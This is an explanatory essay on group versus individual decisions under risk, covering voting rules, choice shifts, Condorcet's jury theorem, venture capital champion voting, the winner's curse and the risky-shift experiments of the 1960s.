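# Do groups choose more cautiously than individuals? Committees, single strong players and the training of AI

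## What it means for a group to choose more cautiously

Psychologists and economists who study group decisions under risk compare what people choose together, as a committee, board, jury or team, with what the same people choose alone. They ask whether the group takes more chances or fewer, and whether it chooses better. Engineers face a similar question when they let several computer programs vote on an answer, or decide whether to train an AI model towards typical answers or bolder ones.

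Whether a group chooses more cautiously than its members depends heavily on its decision rule, the way it combines separate opinions into one choice. In a hypothetical example, five players of a board game must agree on a move. They are choosing between a safe move, which keeps the position quiet, and a sharp move, after which either side could soon be winning. Each player scores both moves by how good the resulting position looks.

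| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sharp move | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 6.2 |

The same five opinions can lead to a cautious choice or a bold one, depending on the rule the group uses to combine them. If the players take a majority vote, they play the safe move, because players 1, 2 and 3 all score it higher. If they average their scores, they play the sharp move, which averages 6.2 against 6 for the safe one. They also play the sharp move if they defer to the most optimistic judge, player 5, but they play the safe move if they defer to the most pessimistic, player 1.

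The rules also differ in whose opinion matters. Suppose player 5 likes the sharp move slightly less and scores it 10. The average drops to 5.8, and the averaging group now plays safe. The voting group still plays safe, and would do so even if player 5 had scored the move 100. Player 3 would have to raise their score from 5 to 7 to change the vote.

None of the five needs to be afraid of risk. Each wants the move with the higher score, but they disagree about which one that is, and the scores don't show who is right. Outvoting player 5 hurts the group if player 5 has seen something the others missed, and helps it if player 5 is mistaken. Over many decisions, the two rules may perform about equally well. Hastie and Kameda, in *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, tested nine decision rules in simulated environments and found that majority voting did about as well as averaging,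 which demands much more effort from the group.

### Risk aversion in one lottery

Economists use a narrower idea of caution, which two lottery tickets can illustrate. One ticket pays $11.50 or $0.30 with equal chances. Its expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is $5.90. Its variance measures spread as the average squared distance of the payoffs from the expected value. Both payoffs are $5.60 away, so the variance is about 31. A safer ticket that pays $6.00 or $4.80 with equal chances has a lower expected value, $5.40, and a variance of only 0.36.

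A person's certainty equivalent for a ticket is the guaranteed amount of money they would find just as good as the ticket. Someone who would trade the first ticket for $4.50, but for no less, has a certainty equivalent of $4.50 and is giving up $1.40 of expected value to avoid the gamble. Preferring a smaller sure gain to a gamble with a higher expected value is called risk aversion. A risk-neutral person would accept no less than $5.90.

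The standard way to measure risk aversion comes from Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. They gave people a menu of paired lotteries and recorded where each person switched to the riskier one. Most people were risk averse, and few liked risk. Multiplying the prizes by twenty, fifty or ninety made people sharply more risk averse when the money was real, but made little difference when it was imaginary. This is a reason to treat questionnaires about hypothetical gambles with some care.

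In *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak offered the two tickets above to students in groups of five. Each student chose between the tickets ten times, as the chance of the higher prize rose from zero to 90%. A risk-neutral person would take the safer ticket five times and then switch. When deciding alone, the students took it 6.31 times on average, which is a common, moderate level of risk aversion.

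A group also has a certainty equivalent, which can differ from that of every member. In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) considered two colleagues who face a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 10. The colleagues differ in how easily a project pleases them, but either one alone would value the bet at zero, its expected value. Both are fallible, and each approves a project with a probability that rises with its appeal. If both must approve, the pair behaves like one person who values the bet the same as a sure loss of 2.5. If one approval is enough, the pair behaves like someone who values it the same as a sure gain of 4.4. Two risk-neutral people can therefore form a risk-averse or a risk-loving committee, depending on the approval rule, and an outsider who saw only the committee's choices could easily mistake the effect of the rule for a trait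 of the members.

### Four things that "cautious" can mean

When people call a committee cautious, they may mean that it accepts less expected value in return for less variance. This is risk aversion again, which researchers can measure cleanly only with paid lotteries, where they set the odds and know how much expected value a group gave up. Nobody knows the true odds of a merger or a chess sacrifice, so a group that makes the safe choice there may think the gamble is a bad one, as players 1, 2 and 3 do, without disliking risk.

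Groups can also be cautious in the sense that they differ less from one another than individuals do. In the students' lottery choices, the standard deviation was 1.30 safe choices among individuals and 0.86 among groups. Very timid and very reckless members had less say, so fewer groups were at either extreme. Some of this is arithmetic, because the middle opinion in each group of five, taken before anyone had spoken, already had a standard deviation of only 0.73. This kind of caution is separate from risk aversion, since groups can cluster tightly around a bold choice. To measure it, researchers need many groups and many individuals facing similar decisions. Lottery experiments provide these, as do the records of investment funds, some of which have one manager and some a team.

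Staying close to convention is also different from avoiding risk. A player who always makes the usual move will sometimes play sharply, because in some positions the sharp move is the usual one. Likewise, people who copy the majority will gamble if the majority gambles. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* relied on this in an experiment where people made 70 choices between risky and safe options, alone or in groups. The researchers predicted that groups would move towards the risky option where it paid more on average, but would not move strongly towards it where it paid less. Studies of conformity measure closeness to convention, as do counts of how often a language model (a program that generates text, like those behind chatbots) gives the most common answer. Neither measures risk aversion unless somebody also works out what the options were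 worth.

A group can also look cautious because it turns down nearly everything. Such a group rarely accepts bad projects, which Csaszar and Eklund call commission errors, but it makes more omission errors by rejecting good ones. If two members each independently have a 50% chance of approving a proposal and both must agree, it passes only 25% of the time. Researchers look for this kind of caution in the records of boards and grant panels, where they can count approvals. Omission errors are harder to count than commission errors, because a bad project that went ahead leaves losses, while a good project that never started usually leaves nothing to inspect. For the same reason, members are more likely to be blamed for accepting a bad project than for rejecting a good one.

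Refusing to act is safe only if the status quo is safe. In *Choice Shifts in Groups*, Eliaz, Ray and Razin modelled a person who, alone, would be indifferent between a safe option and a risky one, and asked which the person would support in a group. Their answer applies to people who dislike adding a little danger to a safe situation more than adding the same amount to one that is already dangerous, a common pattern in experiments on individual choice. If the group needs unanimity to leave a safe status quo, the safe outcome is likely however this person votes. A vote for risk would therefore add danger to a safe situation, so the person votes for safety. If the group falls back on the risky option whenever it fails to agree, the danger is already there, and the person leans towards risk. For example, if a board must be unanimous to close a hazardous plant, deadlock keeps the plant running,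 so the unanimity rule favours the risky option.

### More cautious than whom?

Calling a group's choice "more cautious" implies a comparison, and most researchers have compared it with the average of the choices its members made alone. The difference between the two is called the choice shift. It is a risky shift if the group takes more risk than that average, and a cautious shift if it takes less.

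*Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?* (Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt, 2025) measures the shift between private and group choices. The researchers recruited 492 people in a university canteen in Kiel and formed groups of three. Each group had to agree on one of six numbered lotteries. Lottery 1 was a sure €4 for each member. The next four rose in both risk and expected value, up to a coin flip between €8 and €2. Lottery 6, a flip between €9 and €1, had the same expected value as lottery 5 but more risk, so only someone who enjoys risk had a reason to choose it. Each person also made the same choice privately, and the shift was the group's lottery number minus the person's private one.

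The average can mislead, though. Suppose three members would privately choose lotteries 2, 2 and 5, for an average of 3. If they go with the majority, they take lottery 2, and the researcher records a cautious shift of one step, although nobody has changed their mind. The researcher would have found no shift by comparing the group's choice with that of its median member, the one in the middle when members are ranked by boldness.

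In the study by Ambrus and colleagues, groups made an average of 6.41 safe choices out of ten, compared with 6.31 for individuals. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037) but is only a tenth of a choice. The groups' median members averaged 6.44, which was not significantly different from the groups' average (p = 0.449). The groups' apparent caution came mostly from the skewed spread of opinion, in which the median member was slightly more risk averse than the average.

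Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009) reported in *Group versus individual decision-making*, an earlier version of the same work, that the median member's choice in a single lottery problem became the group's choice 96% of the time. When groups follow their median member, they choose the more popular option more often than individuals do. If 70% of individuals prefer the safe ticket and groups of five form at random and vote, about 84% of the groups will take it. If only 30% prefer it, about 16% of the groups will. A researcher who compared the percentages would find a large cautious shift in the first problem and a large risky shift in the second, even though everyone voted for the ticket they would have chosen alone.

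Not every shift disappears in this way. In Kiel, majority-male groups took more risk than both the average and the median of their members' private choices, while majority-female groups showed no significant shift.

The word "alone" is also ambiguous, because a person deciding alone can choose for themselves or for their group. In one session, Ambrus and colleagues asked students to do both. On average, the students made 6.56 safe choices for themselves and 6.29 for the group. With one small session, that difference could be luck, but it is larger than the difference between groups and individuals that the experiment was designed to study.

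Comparing a group with its best member sets a harder standard and answers a different question, which is whether the group chose well. The comparison needs a task with results that someone can check. Nobody can be best at choosing between lotteries, because there is no correct amount of risk to like. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, considered five judges who answer yes-or-no questions independently. Two are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, so the average judge is right 72% of the time. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time. That is far better than the average judge, since individual mistakes tend to cancel, but worse than asking one of the strong judges, because every vote counts equally and the three weak judges can outvote the two strong ones. If the group instead follows the strong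 judges when they agree, and lets the weak ones break the tie when they don't, it is right 92.7% of the time.

Psychologists say that a group has weak synergy if it does better than its average member and strong synergy if it does better than its best. Real groups can fail to achieve either. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, had 48 small groups of students rank twelve items by their usefulness after a plane crash in northern Canada, and scored the rankings against an expert's. The groups did about as well as their average member (0.21 points worse) and clearly worse than their best (5.50 points worse). Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of language models discuss test questions and found that the teams also fell short of their best member, by between 6.3% and 41.1%, largely because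 they compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's.

The standard is a little unfair to groups. Researchers often identify the best member after the scores are in, and the top score in a group of three partly reflects luck. The group didn't have those scores when it was deciding. The comparison is fairer when a track record, such as a chess rating, identifies the strongest member beforehand.

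### Two opposite reputations

According to Eliaz and colleagues, the conventional wisdom among social psychologists before 1961 was that a group would be more cautious and more inclined to compromise than its members. This is plausible, since a single doubter can often block a proposal and a middling option offends nobody.

In 1961 James Stoner gave people twelve hypothetical dilemmas and found that groups recommended riskier courses than their members had chosen alone. Other researchers soon found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious, and researchers adopted the term "choice shift" to cover both. The idea that groups grow reckless has still survived, and it is plausible for several reasons. Members who share a decision also share the blame for it. Discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. A close-knit group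 may also value agreement above examining the alternatives, a failing that Irving Janis named groupthink.

Results remain mixed even when experiments pay people for their choices. Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2013), in *Risk-taking in social settings*, found that groups took more risk than isolated individuals. Lima de Miranda and colleagues list paid experiments in which groups took more risk than individuals, others in which they took less, and one with no systematic difference. Groups' reputations for caution and for risk-taking can also both be accurate, since a board could turn down nine proposals out of ten and still, on the tenth, back a gamble that no member would have taken alone.

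## What voting rules do to risky proposals

A decision rule can change a group's choices by arithmetic alone, even if the members never talk, don't fear blame and don't want to please one another.

### Averages vary less than opinions

Several reviewers each estimate what a risky project is worth, and their estimates miss the true value in either direction. Let s be the standard deviation of one reviewer's estimate, and let r be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average of n estimates is then

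s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The variance of the sum of the estimates is made up of n individual variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, one for every ordered pair of reviewers. Dividing it by n² gives the formula.

With five reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the average has 60% of the variance of a single estimate and 77% of its standard deviation. If the errors were unrelated, the variance would fall to 20%. With r at 0.5, even a thousand reviewers could not push the variance below 50%, because averaging does not cancel an error that everyone shares.

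None of this makes groups more risk averse, because it doesn't change the average choice. If individuals would on average put 40% of their savings into shares, groups that average their members' wishes will also put in 40% on average, but they will choose extremes such as 10% or 90% less often than individuals would.

Averaging does affect how often a group approves projects if each project must clear a fixed bar. Suppose estimates of some type of project follow a bell curve, and the bar is one standard deviation above the typical estimate. A lone reviewer will approve about 16% of these projects. Five reviewers who average their estimates, with the same correlation of 0.5 between them, will approve about 10%. If the bar is one standard deviation below the typical estimate, the lone reviewer will approve 84% and the five will approve 90%. Averaging, like voting, makes a group more likely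 to reach the verdict that most individual reviewers would reach, so the group will seem timid to people with unusual proposals.

### The member in the middle

The student groups usually followed their median member when they chose lotteries, and majority voting leads to the same result. Suppose five partners must decide how much of a fund to put into a risky venture, and they favour 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. If each partner prefers amounts closer to their own favourite, 20% will beat any other amount in a two-way majority vote, including the average of 34%. The three partners who favour 20% or less will vote for it over anything higher, and the three who favour 20% or more will vote for it over anything lower. Economists call this the median-voter result.

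Here the median is more cautious than the average, but if the partners favoured 10%, 50%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the group would invest 80%, above the average of 66%. Majority rule doesn't inherently favour caution. Whether the group invests more or less than the average depends on whether the outliers are low or high.

The result no longer holds if some members like the middle option least, which can easily happen with risky projects. Suppose a committee of three can reject a project, fund half of it or fund all of it. Ana prefers rejection, then half funding, then full funding. Ben prefers half funding, then full funding, then rejection. Chloe wants full funding, but would rather reject the project than half-fund it, because she thinks half the money would buy nothing. Ana and Chloe prefer rejection to half funding, Ana and Ben prefer half funding to full funding, and Ben and Chloe prefer full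 funding to rejection. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide whether the committee takes the risk.

### When the majority is likely to be right

Some questions about risk have a right answer, such as whether a bridge will hold or whether a chess sacrifice works. The classic result on such questions is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a majority vote between two options and assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those conditions, larger groups (of odd size) are more often right, and their chance of being right approaches certainty as they grow. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five voters, 75% with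 11 and about 98% with 101.

By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes a majority less accurate when each voter is usually wrong. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. People who judge most proposals well may still be wrong more often than right about a particular kind, such as good ideas that look foolish at first. A majority vote on those proposals would then be right less often than one member picked at random.

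Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot isn't enough. It prevents voters from copying one another, but they may still make the same mistake because they read the same misleading report, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room.

Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of cases, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority in a very large group is right in 80% of cases at best, because it almost always gets the misleading ones wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call independence "notoriously violated", proved a more modest theorem under weaker assumptions, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

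### One approval or two

Condorcet's theorem treats all mistakes alike. For a firm or a grant panel, backing a bad project can do much more or less harm than rejecting a good one, and changing the voting rule to make one mistake less likely makes the other more likely. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) analysed this trade-off for two kinds of organisation in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. In a hierarchy, two reviewers must both approve a project. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it, so a project that one rejects goes to the other.

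If two reviewers judge independently and each approves a given type of project with probability p, a hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The table gives the results for two reviewers who each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and for some larger committees of such reviewers.

| Approvals needed | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
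|---|---|---|
| One reviewer deciding alone | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% |
| Three of five | 94% | 16% |
| All of five | 33% | 0.2% |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 83% |

Requiring both approvals rejects most of the bad projects but also more than a third of the good ones, while requiring only one accepts nearly all the good projects and half the bad ones.

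Sah and Stiglitz compare the two rules by looking only at split decisions, because a project that both reviewers approve goes ahead under either rule and one that both reject fails under either. The reviewers disagree on 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. The organisation should therefore accept a project on one approval if the projects that split its reviewers are, taken together, worth having.

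Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a good project gains one unit while a bad one loses one. Out of 100 proposals, requiring both approvals then yields a net 27.5 units and requiring only one yields 22.5, so the stricter rule is better. If a good project gains two units instead, the figures become 59.5 and 70.5, and the looser rule is better. The two rules do equally well when the gain is about 1.3 times the loss. If only one in ten proposals is good, the gain must be nearly 12 times the loss before the looser rule is better.

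Larger committees can set thresholds between these extremes. With five such reviewers and equal numbers of good and bad proposals, requiring three approvals is best if a good project gains about as much as a bad one loses. Requiring two is better once the gain exceeds about six times the loss, and requiring one is better once it exceeds about 56 times. A committee seeking rare, enormous successes should therefore require fewer approvals, even if its members are neutral about risk.

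An organisation can also combine these rules in layers. If two separate pairs of reviewers look at each project, and a project passes when both members of either pair approve it, the organisation will approve 87% of good projects and 17% of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough of these layers would give perfect screening, provided the reviewers do better than chance, and that only the cost of reviewing prevents this. But their result requires the reviewers' errors to be independent. If the two reviewers in the table always made the same mistakes, every rule would approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, so paying for extra reviewers would not improve the decisions.

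### The champion rule in venture capital

Payoffs in venture capital, where firms buy stakes in young companies, favour a low voting threshold because most investments fail and a few succeed enormously. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, asked managing partners at 55 of the largest American firms how their investment committees vote. The committees at the 35 firms that replied had 10.4 partners on average.

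For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% of the firms let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought. Another 30% let a single partner go ahead unless somebody used a veto. This is a champion rule, under which one member's strong support is enough. At the next stage only 20% of firms used champion voting, and by the growth stage, when a company often has revenue, the share was lower still. Most of these firms invest at every stage, so the pattern comes from the same partners changing their rule as companies mature, not from bold firms specialising in young companies.

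Malenko and colleagues' explanation depends on heavy-tailed payoffs, in which a few very large successes supply most of the total value. In their model, a company's value is the sum of many characteristics, such as its technology, its market and its managers. Each partner is an expert on one characteristic and sees only that one. The partners vote yes or no, and all want the investment to make money.

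The makeup of an exceptional company depends on how the characteristics are distributed. If two people's heights add up to an extraordinary total, both are probably very tall, because heights have thin tails. If two people's fortunes add up to ten billion dollars, probably only one of them is a billionaire. Wealth has a heavy tail, and with most heavy-tailed distributions, a huge sum usually comes from one huge term. Mathematicians call this the catastrophe principle.

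With heavy tails, a superstar company is likely to be superb in one respect and mediocre in the others. One partner sees the superb characteristic and votes yes, while the rest see nothing special and vote no. A majority rule therefore rejects the company, while a champion rule accepts it. But the champion rule tends to miss companies that are fairly good in every respect, which a majority would catch, so it does better only if enough of the total value lies in the extreme successes. With thin tails, the best companies are good in all respects and most partners can see it, so the champion rule loses its advantage.

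Data on 8,603 financing rounds fit the assumption that the tail is heaviest in the earliest rounds. At least three quarters of seed investments returned nothing, while the top 1% returned at least about 125 times the money invested. From the third main round onwards, the median investment returned 0.3 times the money and the top 1% returned at least about 20 times. However, these are eventual returns, and the model depends on a heavy tail in what partners can see before they invest, which nobody has measured.

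A numerical example in the 2020 draft illustrates how large the effect could be. Five partners each see one of 20 characteristics, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, and half of all projects fail regardless of quality. Under the champion rule, 3.2% of investments return at least ten times the money, compared with 0.9% under majority rule and 0.65% under unanimity. For a fund that makes 25 investments, the chance of at least one tenfold return is 55.7% under the champion rule, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity. The champion rule has the highest expected value and by far the widest spread of payoffs.

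These percentages depend on the example's assumptions, particularly that the partners' information is independent, which according to the draft exaggerates the difference between the rules. In *Catching outliers*, the version accepted by the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, Malenko and colleagues report the same switch from champion to majority voting and reach the same conclusion about heavy tails. They also report that firms say they use the champion rule to "catch outliers". The survey covers how firms vote but does not show whether those with champion rules earned more.

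The argument reverses when the danger is a rare disaster. A lender can gain only the interest but may lose the whole loan, so one terrible characteristic can outweigh many decent ones. The 2020 draft favours unanimity in such cases, because it lets the one partner who has seen the flaw stop the deal.

The champion rule also depends on partners wanting the same thing. A partner may care too much about their own speciality, or hope that a prominent deal will lead to promotion. Malenko and colleagues model this by letting each partner give extra weight to the characteristic they can see. If the extra weight is large enough, partners push through too many pet projects, and a stricter rule does better. In their draft, they suggest this as one reason the champion rule seems to be rare in the research departments of large companies, despite similar payoffs.

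### The highest estimate is usually too high

Another weakness of following the most enthusiastic partner is that partners make mistakes, so the rule will often follow the person with the largest mistake. This can't happen in the model because it assumes that each partner sees one characteristic perfectly, so a very enthusiastic partner has always seen something real.

Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for a simple case. Someone estimates the value of three options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. If the three options are equally good, the winning estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average, because the option with the most favorable error wins. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, because the errors then have less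 effect on which option wins. When the true values are one unit apart, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. At three units apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07.

Much the same thing happens when several people estimate the value of one thing and the highest estimate decides. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder pays too much. EconPort, an economics teaching site, advises bidders to assume that their own estimate is the highest and to lower it before deciding what to pay. With five independent estimates, the highest is too high by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to about 0.82, because the part of the error that everyone shares does not affect which estimate is highest.

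In the opening example, player 5 scored the sharp move 12. If the five players are equally skilled and their errors are independent, the best simple estimate of the move's value is their average score, 6.2, and the 12 is probably far too high. The scores vary so much that the average has a standard error of about 1.7, so the sharp move's lead of 0.2 over the safe one is too small to show that it is better. Researchers have tried a rule called optimistic selection with programs that play shogi, the Japanese form of chess. The group plays the move of whichever program reports the highest evaluation, so it can choose a move only because one program has overrated it.

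Overestimation does no harm when all the options are equally hard to judge, because the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but it does harm when the choice includes a safe option whose value everybody knows. Suppose the safe option is worth 10 and five novel alternatives are each truly worth 9. If the estimates of the novel options have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, at least one of them will look better than 10 about 93% of the time. A group that trusts its highest estimate will then nearly always gamble, and on average do worse than if it had chosen the safe option, even if no member likes risk.

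To correct for this, pull every estimate towards the typical value before comparing them. If true values and errors both follow bell curves and vary about as much as each other, each estimate should move halfway. How far to discount an extreme estimate depends on whether true values or errors have the heavier tail. If true values are sometimes extreme and errors aren't, an enormous estimate is probably close to the truth, and the group should take the champion seriously. The same estimate should carry almost no weight if people sometimes make huge errors about projects that are never exceptionally good. Which of these cases applies is the central dispute about champion rules, and it is hard to settle without a record of what past champions backed and how it turned out.

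### Voters adjust to the rule

Reviewers in the model of Sah and Stiglitz approve 80% of good projects whether their vote is decisive or one of five. Real voters may behave differently once they know the rule. Under a champion rule, where one approval is enough, a yes changes the outcome only when everyone else has said no, which is a bad sign. Under unanimity, it matters only when everyone else has said yes, which is a good sign. A voter who understands this should demand more of a project under a champion rule and less under unanimity. The partners in the model of Malenko and colleagues adjust in this way.

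In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke describe how the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson believed it was missing good companies because it required too many votes. It changed its rule to require only one partner's support. Its partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted.

Piezunka and Schilke ran ten experiments to test whether the threshold itself causes this. Participants played partners in a venture capital firm, read short profiles of nine start-ups adapted from real companies, and voted on whether to invest in each. In the first experiment, 140 business students in teams of three to five expected their grade to depend on their team's results. Teams gained two points for a successful investment and lost one for a failure. Students who knew that one yes vote would commit their team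 voted for an average of 2.86 start-ups, while those whose teams needed two yes votes voted for 3.89.

In a second experiment, with 351 people from an online seminar, participants voted for an average of 3.74 start-ups when one yes vote was enough to invest, 4.22 when the team needed two and 4.65 when it needed three. They also voted for more start-ups when investments were easier to block, averaging 5.26 if a single no was enough and 4.66 if blocking took three. Letting teams talk before voting weakened the effect of the threshold but did not clearly remove it.

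Fear of being the only supporter seems to be a large part of the reason. In one experiment, a single yes vote was always enough. Participants who first wrote about what it would mean to cast the only yes vote supported 3.45 start-ups, compared with 3.84 for those who wrote about something unrelated. In another experiment, executives received extra information about some start-ups and knew that their teammates had extra information about the others. The threshold strongly affected their votes on start-ups their teammates knew more about, but had no detectable effect on their votes on start-ups they knew more about themselves. The threshold also made virtually no difference to their answers on a hypothetical version of Holt and Laury's lottery menu, so it probably did not affect their votes by changing their taste for risk.

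This last experiment is mildly encouraging for champion rules. These rules depend on support from the partner who has seen something the others missed, and people in that position did not hold back. Those who knew less became choosier, which should reduce the number of bad projects approved because one person was enthusiastic without good reason.

It is less certain how far voters' caution offsets the effect of a lower threshold. In a rough calculation from the students' averages, assuming independent votes and equally attractive start-ups, a five-person team that needs two yes votes would fund about 72% of the start-ups. If the threshold fell to one and nobody voted differently, it would fund 94%. With the more guarded votes that students cast under the one-vote rule, it would fund 85%, so their caution would cancel about two fifths of the increase. When Piezunka and Schilke pooled 50 real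 teams from two of the experiments, the number of investments did not differ significantly between the one-vote and two-vote rules (p = 0.09). With so few teams, that result is compatible with voters' caution cancelling all or only part of the effect of the lower threshold.

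## Discussion experiments with hypothetical dilemmas

A voting rule can make a group bolder or more cautious without changing any member's opinion, but discussion can change the opinions themselves. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists ran hundreds of experiments on how discussion changes opinions. In most of them, students advised imaginary people who faced risky decisions.

### The choice dilemmas questionnaire

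The usual questionnaire, by the psychologists Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan, describes twelve people who must each choose between a safe course and a riskier one with a better payoff. In one dilemma, an electrical engineer has a secure job at a large company, with a modest salary and a good pension. A small new firm offers him more money and a share in the ownership, but it may not survive. The reader chooses the lowest chance of the firm's success at which the engineer should take the new job. The options are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in 10, and a lower number means a riskier answer. A reader who thinks the engineer should refuse whatever the odds gets a score of 10.

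As with the lotteries, a group can show a shift merely by following its median member. Researchers learn more if they also ask each member for a private answer afterwards, when the members no longer have to agree.

In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner (1961) gave the questionnaire to management students, who answered alone and then in groups that had to agree. The groups accepted longer odds than their members had accepted alone, contrary to expectations at the time.

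Management students might think that boldness is part of their job, so Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, gave the same twelve dilemmas to students of other subjects. They formed 14 groups of men and 14 of women, nearly all with six members. The students answered alone, discussed each dilemma until they agreed, and then answered privately again. Both the men's and women's groups agreed on riskier answers than their members had first given, by less than one chance in ten per dilemma on average. The later private answers were riskier too, so the members had not merely gone along with the group. Students who answered the questionnaire twice without a discussion did not shift.

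### From risky shift to group polarisation

Even in the early experiments, a few dilemmas produced different results. In one, a couple who had begun to disagree sharply had to decide whether to marry anyway, and groups tended to be more cautious about it than their members.

Researchers then wrote new dilemmas to produce cautious shifts. Myers and Twenge, in *Social Psychology*, describe one about Roger, a young father with a secure, badly paid job and no savings. He is thinking of selling his life insurance to buy shares that might triple or fall steeply in value. Most people advise Roger to be careful, and they become more careful after discussion. By contrast, most people are fairly willing to let the engineer take a chance, and discussion makes them more willing.

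Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that discussion also makes opinions more extreme when no risk is involved. They asked French schoolboys to rate their opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. The boys' average opinion of de Gaulle was mildly favourable and rose from 0.90 to 1.18 after discussion, while their opinion of Americans was mildly unfavourable and fell from −0.61 to −1.09. Moscovici and Zavalloni concluded that the risky shift was one case of a more general tendency, group polarisation.

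These figures come from a review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, *Group-Induced Extremization*, which found the same pattern in ten published studies. In one of them, David Myers and George Bishop sorted students by racial prejudice and had like-minded groups discuss race relations. On a scale from −9 to +9, the less prejudiced groups moved from 2.94 to 3.41, while the more prejudiced groups moved in the opposite direction, to −3.01. Another study used hypothetical dilemmas and a seven-point scale on which low numbers meant risk. Groups moved from 2.42 to 1.67 where people had leaned towards risk, and from 5.27 to 5.45 where they had leaned towards caution. Only the move towards risk was statistically reliable.

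Lamm and colleagues pointed out that a group can polarise without any of its members becoming more extreme. In their example, four people hold positions of +5, +2, +1 and −2, an average of +1.5. After discussion, the dissenter moves from −2 to 0 and nobody else moves. The average rises to +2, so the group counts as more extreme, although the only person who moved became more moderate. The median stays at +1.5. Lamm and colleagues attributed much of the published evidence to minorities giving way like this, either because the majority had more arguments or because the minority felt pressure to conform. They thought this was only part of the explanation, because one study had found that discussion also made individual positions more extreme.

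It matters to a committee which of these has happened. If a board's one cautious member has given in, the board will make the decision its majority wanted all along. But if discussion has made the majority bolder, the board may accept a gamble that no member would have accepted beforehand.

### Shared responsibility

Wallach, Kogan and Bem thought that groups take more risk because their members share the responsibility. If the engineer's new firm collapses, each adviser can tell themselves that five other people gave the same advice. This explanation implies that groups should move towards risk whatever the dilemma, and that deciding together causes the shift.

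*The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking* (Wallach and Kogan, 1964) reports an experiment with 360 students that separated discussion from joint decision. Groups that discussed the dilemmas without having to agree still moved towards risk. Groups that had to agree without discussion settled near the average of their members' answers. These results are hard to reconcile with a theory that attributes the shift to joint decisions. Wallach and Kogan proposed that discussion creates emotional ties, which make people feel less alone with the consequences even when each answers separately.

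Some support for this comes from *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, in which Runyan asked groups to agree on a gamble for somebody outside the group. Groups of friends chose riskier gambles than groups of strangers. Groups that only gave advice also chose riskier gambles than groups whose decision was binding, as one would expect if responsibility makes people more cautious. But all of these people were in groups, so the experiment can't show that sharing responsibility makes a group bolder than a person alone.

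Shared blame has more trouble explaining the cautious shifts. It might lead six advisers to let the engineer gamble, but it gives them no reason to be more protective of Roger's life insurance than each of them was alone. Nor does it explain why schoolboys thought better of de Gaulle after discussion. Shared responsibility may still add to the risks that real committees take, since their members can be held accountable for decisions such as approving a loan. Experiments that pay people and measure blame test that better than asking for advice to a fictional engineer.

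### Risk as an admired value

In 1965 the psychologist Roger Brown proposed that people admire boldness in some situations and prudence in others. Each person likes to think they have at least as much of the admired quality as their peers. When group members compare their choices, many discover that they are only average, and they become bolder or more prudent to catch up. Most of the arguments raised in discussion also favor the admired side.

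People seem to think they lean further than their peers in whichever direction most people lean. Myers, Wong and Murdoch, in *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift* (1971), asked 138 American students to answer six dilemmas and guess the average student's answers. On dilemmas where people leaned towards risk, the students would accept odds of success of about 3.4 in 10 and thought their peers would want between 4.3 and 4.7. On dilemmas where people leaned towards caution, they tended to think they were more careful than their peers.

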